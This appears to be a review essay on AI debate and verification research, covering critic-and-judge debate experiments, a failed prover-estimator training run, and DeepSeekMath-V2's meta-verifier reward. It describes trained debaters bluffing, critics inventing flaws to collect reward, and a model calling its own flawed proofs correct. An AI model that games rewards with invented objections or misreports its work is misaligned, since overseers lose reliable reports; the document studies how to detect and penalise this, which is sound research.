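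One model proposed an answer and argued for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic. They scored judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge that accepts every answer scores badly. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer for itself.

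| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

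The last two results are not statistically different from zero. A simpler prompt reduced the third gain to 7.3 points.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's statement as a claim to check. Neither condition was met in the last two pairings. The gpt-oss judge checked much less once a critic had spoken and mostly summarised what each side had said.

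Five pairings can't show which condition matters more, because the two always held or failed together. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a June rewrite of the work, added mathematics problems and described a minimum level of capability for the judge. The May paper had found that a judge's ability to solve the problems didn't predict the results. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of its puzzles alone and benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its programming problems and did not. But the puzzles were much harder, so these percentages are a poor guide to which judge was more capable.

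Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected right answers about as often as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged, so developers could leave out that stage to avoid easy rebuttals to the critic.

This seems to conflict with DeepMind's finding that a rebuttal helped its weakened judge. A likely reason is that the critics in the May study were not trained to win. They usually erred by approving a bad answer rather than by inventing an objection to a good one. DeepMind's Bob had learned to bluff, so Alice had more to gain from answering him.

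### A prover and an estimator that hardly learned

DeepMind trained its debaters on a simple game without theoretical guarantees. Guan and Hou tried prover-estimator debate, which has theorems about what good players will do. Their training failed, and they blame a mismatch between the incentives that the theory guarantees and what models can learn through gradient-based training.

They began with two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, and multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each of up to 100 rounds worked as follows:

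1. The models debated each question three times.
2. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, ruled on the last subclaim by a majority of several votes.
3. Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the rulings.
4. Every fifth round, they updated the prover by reinforcement learning. It earned reward for exposing wrong probabilities and for reaching correct answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

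The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear improvement either. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave each a probability near 50%.

Guan and Hou call the failure structural and say that model size doesn't explain it, but their evidence doesn't establish this. A mismatch between incentives and learning would show up if the models learned to pursue their rewards and still ended up with bad answers. This prover was updated in only about 20 of 100 rounds and never learned to pursue its reward, so the experiment can't show what the incentives would have led to.

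The estimator's failure is even weaker evidence about incentives, because Guan and Hou trained it directly on the stronger model's rulings, not on the game's payoffs. It failed at an ordinary prediction task in which the rulings were noisy and the subclaims were badly written. The theorems assume a reliable judge and a stable argument, which this experiment lacked.

The debates were also too shallow to test obfuscated arguments, and nobody planted hidden flaws to test the estimator. Guan and Hou acknowledge these limits and don't think their results refute the protocol. They propose starting with subclaims that a program can check, then training the estimator until its probabilities are reliable before training the prover. If a capable prover then kept earning high rewards for wrong answers, that would support their explanation.

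### Paying only for real objections

Elasky and colleagues cite work from before anyone trained critics in debates like DeepMind's. Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and McAleese and colleagues in 2024 found that critiques from trained AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. But the critics could also report flaws that did not exist, and a person has to spend time on each false report.

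*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to penalise such reports, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used while training a model to write and grade mathematical proofs. Mathematicians first scored sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). A model called the verifier then listed the problems in each proof and gave its own score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

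This already discouraged objections to good proofs, since a verifier that gave 0 to a proof the experts had scored 1 received no reward. But if a proof really was flawed, the verifier could invent a flaw and still receive the full reward by giving the right score.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, a model that reads the proof and the critique and judges whether the reported problems are real and justify the score. Mathematicians graded sample critiques to train it. Apart from a check on formatting, the verifier's reward became:

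reward = (1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|) × quality of the critique

A critique that invented a flaw in a bad proof used to receive a reward of 1. It now receives 0 if the meta-verifier rates its quality as 0. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained just as accurate.

DeepMind's Bob faced no such check. Suppose Alice's solution is right and would win all eight votes. Bob gets a reward of 0.125 for an invented objection that changes one vote, and 0 for conceding. If a checker approved 10% of invented objections and Bob were rewarded only for approved ones, he would still average 0.0125 per objection, so he would keep inventing them. If he also lost 0.05 for each rejected objection, he would lose about 0.03 on average and do better to concede. A real objection that changed four votes and had a 90% chance of approval would still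 bring him about 0.45 on average.

DeepSeek's training also rewards a model for admitting its own mistakes. When Shao and colleagues asked the model to write a proof and assess it, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. In the reward, they weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the accuracy of the self-assessment at 0.24. A worthless proof earns 0 if the model calls it complete and 0.24 if the model describes its flaws accurately. Zero-sum scoring doesn't give a debater this reason to admit a mistake.

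### Who checks the checker

At first, mathematicians supplied the labels for both the verifier and the meta-verifier. Shao and colleagues argue that each level of checking is easier than the one below, because it takes less skill to confirm a reported flaw than to find it. As the proofs grew harder to grade, they automated the labels:

1. The verifier examines the same proof many times.
2. Whenever it reports a problem, the meta-verifier assesses the report several times, and the majority decides whether to accept it.
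3. If enough accepted reports give the proof the lowest score that any report gave it, that score becomes its label.
4. If no attempt finds a genuine problem, the proof counts as correct.
5. Shao and colleagues discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. In quality checks, its labels agreed well with the experts' judgements.

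But the same model had learned both to verify proofs and to check those verifications, so a false step it doesn't detect could pass every vote. The rise in critique quality to 0.96 is also weak evidence, because the meta-verifier that measured it had supplied part of the reward.

Outside evidence is stronger. Mathematicians graded the finished model's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. When it failed to solve a problem completely, it usually identified the real gaps in its proof. Experts can still grade these problems, so the results don't show how the method would work on problems they can't grade.

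The fourth step in the labelling procedure labels a proof correct by default. If the proof has a flaw that no attempt can find, the next verifier therefore trains on a wrong label. Even if other evidence shows that the conclusion is false, a critic gets no credit for pointing this out, because the meta-verifier accepts only specific problems.
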